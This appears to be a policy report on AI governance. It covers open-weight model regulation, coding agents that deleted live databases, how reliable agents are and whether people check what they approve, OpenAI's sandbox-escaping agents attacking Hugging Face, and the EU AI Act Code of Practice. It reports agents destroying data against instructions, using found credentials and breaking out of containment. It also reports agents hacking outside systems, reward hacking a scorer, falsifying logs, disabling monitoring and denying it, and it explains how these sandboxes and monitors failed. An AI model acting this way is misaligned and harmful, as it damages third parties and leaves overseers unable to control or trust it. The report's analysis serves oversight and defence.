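Some American proposals would encourage open models instead of restricting them. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority because most of the capable ones are now Chinese. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. A safe harbour usually protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions, so legislators could offer it only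 to developers who had tested their models after hostile retraining. Neither proposal would make existing Chinese models safer, and a malicious user could still choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

A national ban has the same problem, because an American law can't easily stop a company in Beijing from publishing a file. In August, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, according to Axios. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) questions whether anyone could implement a ban at all. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only if applied at the right points.

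Hardware may be one such point. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up about 320 gigabytes of memory even at one byte each, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Many users would therefore have to rent computers, and a government could require hosting companies to refuse customers running known dangerous versions. This would not stop a state or a rich criminal group with its own machines. Hosting companies would also have to inspect what their customers run, which would remove some of the privacy that makes open-weight models attractive.

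Delaying publication is a more modest measure, and one developer has already tried it. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough to find some flaws in important software but probably not enough for most organisations to install the patches. A three-month delay would lengthen a gap of four to seven months to one of seven to ten, provided the other leading developers of open-weight models waited too.

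## A coding agent that deleted a live database

Vetting users, filtering requests and withholding weights can keep a capable model from people who would misuse it. These measures do little to prevent a model from causing damage while working for an honest user. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit erased a customer's live database, even though the customer had told it not to change anything.

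### The Replit incident

The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was trying "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs the code. The deletion came after nine days of work, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands that erased records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It could reach them because Replit used one database for both testing and the live app, which Lemkin had not realised.

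When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent's reply called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and gave panic as the reason, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). The reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation on request, accurate or not. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

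The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation already said a rollback would restore database changes. SaaStr accuses the agent of concealment but also notes that the agent had no access to this documentation, so its false statement about rollback may have been a guess. A user who believed the statement could have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its restore function and started work on a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. NDTV reported that Masad also offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. SaaStr believes separating the databases would have prevented the deletion, but says the planning mode still does not truly enforce a freeze.

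### A similar deletion in 2026

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes a similar failure on April 24, 2026. Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

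The agent deleted the live database using an access token, a kind of password for software, that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored beside the database. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive version-control commands unless the user requested them.

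The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that could not see their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab on the company's blog. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both.

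Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens covering a single project, but admits that the company did not make it obvious which token to choose. On either account, a token meant for managing domains allowed far more than that task required.

In a similar loss in October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted an entire season of a Swedish television show, according to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*.

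### Why forbidding certain answers does not help

Lemkin and Crane had legitimate goals, so there was no malicious request to refuse. Programmers also delete databases as part of ordinary work, such as clearing out old test data. The same command can be harmless on one database and ruin a business on another, so a developer can't ban the model from ever producing it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes two common causes of harm from agents. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes steps the user wouldn't approve of, for example by using a password it happened to find. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. The PocketOS agent seems to have done both.

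Instructions are a poor safeguard against either. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 56, the agent did not follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes the software had condensed a long session to save space and dropped the instruction from the text the model was working from, a problem that a better model would not fix. Instructions planted in material that an agent reads can also redirect it.

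Limits on agents therefore have to rely on permissions, human approval and the ability to undo actions. Each has a drawback. An agent without access to the live database cannot repair it during an outage, and delayed deletion keeps data that a customer may want gone immediately.

Whether an agent's actions can be undone deserves more attention than it gets. Zhong and colleagues found that the loss was at least partly permanent in 40% of the reports where they could tell whether the user recovered. People probably report serious losses more often than minor ones, so the true share may be lower. They also built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tests with hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. The file system cannot reverse some harms, such as the leak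 of a password.

### An example: 100 steps at 99% reliability

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such tasks without error, it would need to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

Most errors in a long task don't matter much if someone can find and correct them. Suppose only 5 of the 100 steps are irreversible, such as deleting data or sending a payment. The chance of a mistake in at least one of those five is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. If a reviewer checks only those 5 steps instead of all 100 and catches 80% of the mistakes, the risk falls to about 1%.

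The agent will still make an error in about 63% of tasks, so this arrangement depends on someone noticing the reversible errors. In Zhong and colleagues' sample, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. Software also has to identify the irreversible steps correctly, which is difficult when a command's effect depends on what it is connected to.

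### How reliable agents are

Developers usually report how often an agent succeeds, which does not show whether it will succeed at the same task twice. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions and introduced technical faults. Reliability improved only slightly over that period, although the models became much more accurate.

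Consistency was a particular weakness. On the study's measure, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Newer models broke rules less often in simulated customer service, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The study covers only two sets of tasks and predates the strongest models of late 2026.

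METR measures time horizons, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes at a given success rate. In November 2026 it reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models at a 50% success rate. A company would not give an agent that fails half the time access to its live database. No one has yet directly measured horizons at the level of reliability that matters most for irreversible actions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones. METR expects the 99% horizon to improve at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are alike.

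### Whether people check what they approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

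The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also trying to persuade users to adopt an automated check. But independent research has found similar results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. Participants who were asked about every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. About a third of this group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

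Yan also let some participants set rules in advance, such as never deleting anything. This group blocked fewer unrequested actions. They set 81% of their rules to "ask", which left the decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants felt in control under every arrangement. Interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also suggest that people often don't notice when their oversight lapses.

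Automation bias is part of the problem. A request may also lack the information a reviewer needs, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues. If PocketOS's agent had asked Crane for permission to delete a volume, he would have seen an identification number and perhaps the agent's mistaken belief that the volume held test data.

Asking for approval less often should help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to show that referring every action to a person can be less safe than referring a few. But this may not be enough. In the 100-step example, a reviewer who caught 17% of mistakes on the five irreversible steps would reduce the risk only from 4.9% to 4.1%. Making four of those steps reversible would reduce it to 1% without a reviewer, provided someone noticed the mistakes in time.

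People review an agent's plans more carefully than its individual permission requests. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, but only 3% of the requests. Many of these rejections may reflect preferences about design rather than safety, but a plan at least shows what the agent is trying to do. Interfaces could also state plainly whether an action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends.

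Companies are increasingly replacing routine human approval with checks by a second AI model. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers, and the company made it the default for many users in August 2026. In earlier tests it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

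### Who is liable

Several parties could share responsibility for a deletion like PocketOS's: the customer who stored the token, the maker of the coding tool, the developer of the model and the hosting company. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and contacted lawyers. How much a customer can recover often depends on the contract, in which software companies commonly cap their liability.

An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system acted autonomously. A claimant must still prove the rest of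 the case, including that the defendant's conduct caused the harm.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and does not require a claimant to prove negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers the destruction of data only for individuals who do not use the data professionally, so neither SaaStr nor PocketOS could have relied on it.

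Liability would do the most good if it fell on whoever could most easily have prevented the loss. Replit could separate its databases for every customer at once, whereas each customer would have had to discover the problem alone. The case against Railway is a little weaker because it offered tokens with narrower permissions, but it could have added the missing delay.

### Rules and standards for agents

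Few binding rules address ordinary failures of this kind. The losses at SaaStr and PocketOS were far below the thresholds in California's SB 53, and incident-reporting rules elsewhere also concern more serious harm. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is not binding. Singapore's government published a framework for agents in January 2026 that advises organisations to limit what agents can access and to require human approval at important points, but it is not binding either.

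*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes three levels of control in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's agent service can hand a task back to a person, who can change the details before the agent continues.

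Crane proposes minimum requirements for any service that lets agents delete data: a confirmation that the agent cannot complete by itself, access tokens limited to particular operations, and backups stored away from the original data. A regulator could check all three without testing a model's judgement. Such rules would have to cover hosting companies as well as AI developers, because a host that delays deletions protects customers whichever agent they use.

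## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, found other people's login details online and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack it. The attack resembled the PocketOS data loss, which happened because an agent used a password it had found by chance, but was on a much larger scale. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack.

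### Warning signs from May onwards

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI gave the agents no direct internet access but let them install software through an internal service that could reach the internet. The agents exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet themselves.

Similar problems had begun during training. On May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open, and it tried and failed to break through to the internet. Four days later another agent left a note on the software service asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board among agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet.

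OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to stop this before the break-in:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents had gone online without permission.
- On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On July 5, after the agents' traffic had crashed the software service, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They blocked the flaws they knew about and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

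The repairs worked for about a day. By July 8 agents had regained internet access and started a new message board. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident had not understood how significant the agents' communication was.

In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should have". The stronger wording is fairer, because an agent getting online from a closed test already shows that the sandbox doesn't work.

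### The break-in and its discovery

Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service. They gained full control of at least one machine, took login details for internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's timeline, a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem connected to ExploitGym or a related test. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on other services, two of them only to read data.

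Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI tools, removed the intruder and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system but does not name the model, because the company had not yet identified it.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Its agents were still active. On July 19 they gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored passwords and other secrets. A security alert that day led OpenAI to stop ExploitGym. On July 20 investigators found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved, and OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day. It told the public on July 21.

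OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to recognise that its own agents had taken part. By then, Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI acted only after an alert about the agents' activity inside its own systems. If the agents had attacked only outside companies, OpenAI might have taken longer to notice.

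### The safeguards OpenAI had switched off

OpenAI ran the test with the models' refusals reduced and without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. A model that refuses a hacking task fails it even if it has the skill, so full refusals would have hidden the ability OpenAI wanted to measure. Developers need to know what a model can do before they can decide how to protect it. OpenAI had removed refusals for the same reason when it tested gpt-oss. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, who called the testing "totally normal".

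With those limits reduced, safety depended mainly on the sandbox. At this stage, a developer may be running its newest and least understood model with the fewest safeguards and asking it to do dangerous things. A rule that covered only released models would not apply then, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity. It gives several kinds of evidence:

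- Its filters would have flagged the models' answers to the ExploitGym tasks as unsafe.
- In preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and software around its products cut the models' tendency to attack outside their task more than a hundredfold.
- A second AI model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each session OpenAI checked.

The first point is true but not very helpful, because a filter that blocks hacking would also have blocked the legitimate test. The other two are more useful. A reviewer could let an agent attack its assigned target while stopping it from attacking anything else, so OpenAI could probably have kept this kind of safeguard on without spoiling its measurements.

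Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs very many agents. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a reduction that applied evenly across them would have left about 7. Seven agents would have had fewer discoveries to share and might have failed, but a single agent found the login details that the others then used. OpenAI also ran these experiments after the attack, when it knew what to look for, and no outsider has checked them.

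### What outside investigators found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model involved, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). The research prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, accounted for most of the remaining activity.

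The agents organised themselves. One sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board during its active periods. Others persuaded agents that were nearly out of time to sacrifice their own tasks in experiments that might help the rest.

Many agents also tried to disguise their cheating. In at least 96 of about 1,300 session records, an agent had falsified the record of what a command did. The examples the investigators noticed were all small, obvious trials, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to find.

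The agents mostly tried to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed to try to deceive people. The distinction could matter under SB 53's deception test, because the statute does not settle whether fooling a scoring program counts as deceiving the developer.

The investigation had significant limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free computing on its models. The records were too long for them to read in full, so they relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, training methods and response to the incident, so the findings are good evidence of what the agents did but can't show whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

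### The pursuit of a test score

OpenAI attributes the attack largely to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score. In July it said the agents had been trying to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the scorer to reject any answer they had not earned properly, so they spent days looking for ways to trick it.

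OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that OpenAI let work longer were more likely to find the board and join in.

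Training had encouraged this persistence. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the setup, copied the original and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that probing for such flaws became more common during one of the training runs behind the research prototype. A developer can't simply punish every shortcut, because finding an efficient one is often what a user wants.

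OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should help with impossible tasks, but test designers can't always tell which tasks are impossible, and a model rewarded for stopping might learn to abandon tasks that are merely hard.

### Whether the agents went rogue

Many headlines called the agents "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed, telling Scientific American that the system had done what OpenAI asked and that "its way out of it was to cheat, basically." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals. He said that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

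Both men spoke in July, before OpenAI published extracts from the agents' reasoning. The extracts support Woodward's view of the motive, since the agents were pursuing a score and showed no wish to harm Hugging Face. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that the agents simply did as they were told. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated over the harm, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part, one because the attack was "clearly unethical".

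Most of the agents therefore crossed a limit that at least some of them had recognised. OpenAI's experiments suggest that clearer instructions would probably have reduced the number that did so, but a developer can't rely on instructions alone when agents may accept new ones from each other.

### Other incidents disclosed in 2026

In September the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened public and non-public files in June. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, considered the direct effects minor but complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam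 Altman, about the delay in disclosing the breach.

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

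On October 9 Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal. But a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

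Later that month OpenAI described two cases of agents treating routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. These cases are more worrying in one respect than a break-in at an outside company, because a developer relies on its monitoring to discover other problems.

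It is hard to say how common such incidents are. Companies run huge numbers of tests, and developers found these cases partly because the Hugging Face attack led them to search their old records. But the incidents involved several companies and many kinds of task, so a fault specific to ExploitGym can't explain them all.

### Separate layers of containment

OpenAI's sandbox failed partly because many agents shared a single service that had internet access. Suppose a sandbox has two barriers, each with a 2% chance of failing during a test. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail in about 1 test in 2,500. If both depend on the same software, one flaw can break both, and the chance that both fail stays close to 1 in 50.

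OpenAI now requires risky code to run inside virtual machines, which are software imitations of separate computers. It has placed one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the wider group of machines. It is also developing tools that use its own models to search for flaws. These changes address the shared weakness, but a developer rarely knows about every flaw, as the failed repairs of early July illustrated.

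Saxe suggested that OpenAI should have disconnected its test environment from the rest of the world, though he acknowledged that he did not know the details of its setup. Staff would then have to load the necessary software in advance, which would slow testing. That delay seems well worth accepting for hacking tests without filters.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

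### Suspending internet access

After the incidents it disclosed in October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This should prevent agents from sending police tips or misusing government websites during tests. Suspending access would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents had no direct internet connection but created one themselves.

Suspension also makes some tests less realistic. A company that sells an agent for booking flights needs to know how it behaves on real websites, and a saved copy of an airline's page can't respond in all the ways the live page does. If developers never test agents online, customers may be the first to discover how they misbehave there. A sensible compromise would be to restore access gradually for ordinary tasks, with close monitoring, and keep hacking tests offline.

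### Monitoring with the power to stop a test

OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on the tests involved in the attack. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

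An earlier alert helps only if someone acts on it. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in, and responders correctly identified its source, but the test continued. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, responders would not have needed to prove in June that the agents were dangerous before pausing the test.

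The rule will work only if false alarms are rare. In a test with 50,000 agents, a monitor that wrongly raised a severe alert for 0.1% of them would produce 50 false alarms. If each took 30 minutes to review, they would take up 25 hours of staff time, and tired staff might start to dismiss alerts. OpenAI is also working on ways to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

Reading a model's reasoning works well when the model states its plans openly, as these agents did. They tampered with the records of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on what they write in their reasoning. If a developer rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, its models could learn to hide their plans, and monitoring their reasoning would be much less useful.

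Agents must also be unable to reach the monitor. During the July attack on OpenAI's own systems, agents read secrets that included login details for parts of the company's security monitoring tool. A developer should therefore run its monitoring on separate systems, with passwords that no agent can obtain, and have a person approve any change to the monitoring.

### Telling the people affected

OpenAI told Hugging Face of its agents' role about a day after the July 19 alert. Other victims waited far longer. Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026) reports that Australia learned of the Medicare breach nearly three months after it happened. Albanese called this "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). Philadelphia's police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

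Delay can do real damage even when the intrusion was minor. An organisation that doesn't know an agent has copied its passwords will not change them, and somebody else may find the passwords. OpenAI's agents left some of what they took from Hugging Face in public places online.

The case for a legal duty to warn victims is stronger here than when spies misuse a model, because the developer controls the agents and a warning would not tip off an outside attacker. Legislators could require a warning within, say, 72 hours after a developer has good reason to believe that its agents entered an organisation's systems.

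However, a deadline that starts when a developer discovers an intrusion gives the developer a reason not to look for one. The rule would also need to make developers record their agents' outside connections and review those records promptly. The warning then has to reach someone who can act on it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported emails and text messages that showed delays within the Australian government too.

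## The EU AI Act and its first enforcement test

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already requires developers to report some incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. The act is best known for its rules on particular uses of AI, but it also has a chapter on general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce that chapter on August 2, 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted its agents' role in the attack. The Commission must now determine whether a law written largely for products on the market also applies to a model that does harm while its developer is testing it.

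### Which models have the heaviest duties

Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

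The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (Mills, 2026, *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*), a tenth of California's threshold. The 25,000 chips that would need about four months to reach California's threshold would reach the EU's in about 12 days. Many of the recent Claude models that fall below California's threshold are therefore probably above the EU's, though Anthropic has not published exact figures.

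A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used. The Commission can also change the threshold, or designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk after considering the model's test results, size, training data and reach. California's officials can only recommend changes to their threshold, so the EU is better placed to deal with strong models that need little computing power.

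Providers of models with systemic risk have four main duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user might, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and intrusion.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in general terms. The 2025 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to meet them. In its safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and find its own way of showing that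 it does.

A signatory writes a framework describing how it manages risk, much as large developers must in California. Before releasing a model, it identifies and analyses the systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It also runs lighter tests during development and monitors the model after release.

#### The four specified risks

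Every signatory must consider four risks:

- **Weapons:** the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making them much easier for malicious people to carry out.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
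- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The cyber category is broader than California's because it includes help given to a human attacker. The 2025 espionage campaign, in which people approved the main steps, would fit that category better than SB 53's clause on attacks without meaningful oversight. The manipulation category has no equivalent in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

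Everyday malfunctions are not among the four systemic risks that the Code names. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code mentions unreliability as a possible source of them, but an agent that deletes one company's database does not cause harm on a systemic scale.

#### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

For each of the four risks, the provider defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider explains which safeguards each tier requires and why they would make the risk acceptable. It also adds a safety margin, because tests may miss an ability and users may get around a safeguard.

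Suppose a provider's biological tier begins when a model lets novices complete laboratory tasks at twice their usual rate. In a trial, the model raises the rate to 1.7 times the usual, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.6. The central estimate is below the tier, but with a sensible safety margin the provider would treat the model as having reached it and add the safeguards. Anthropic applied similar reasoning to Claude Opus 4.

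When testing a model, providers must try to draw out its abilities at least as skilfully as the attackers they are worried about, which can mean retraining it or giving it better tools. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the provider has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. Samwald and colleagues suggest that 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations.

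If the risk is unacceptable, the Code bars a signatory from developing the model further, offering it to customers or using it until the signatory has fixed the problem. This goes further than SB 53, because a signatory might have to stop training a model as well as delay its release.

#### Choosing safeguards

The Code gives examples of safeguards without requiring any particular one. They include filtering training data, screening requests and answers, training the model to refuse, limiting access to vetted users and withholding the weights at first. The chosen safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how the provider releases the model.

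That condition matters most for open-weight models, whose refusals users can remove. A developer publishing a model in a dangerous tier would have to show that its safeguards withstand retraining, and no current method reliably withstands it. The Act gives open-source models some exemptions, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) notes, but they do not remove the duties that come with systemic risk. Mills reports that more than 30 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, warned in July 2026 that restricting open-weight models would concentrate AI in too few hands.

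The Code requires providers to test their safeguards with the best available methods, including attacks, and to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough for the risk. It sets no numerical threshold, such as China's 95% refusal target or a maximum number of successful jailbreaks. Officials could check a fixed percentage more easily, but meeting one would be little evidence that the safeguards can stop a determined attacker who can keep trying.

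#### Protecting the weights and reporting incidents

Signatories must protect unreleased weights against at least insiders and capable criminal groups. Samwald and colleagues describe the outside threat as a group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The measures include sandboxes to stop a model from copying its own weights elsewhere.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable open-weight model exists. The exemption makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they could download for free. But it will cover more models as open-weight models improve, and a weakly protected company may hold other things worth stealing, such as customers' data.

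The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

| What the model contributed to | Days after the provider learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 |

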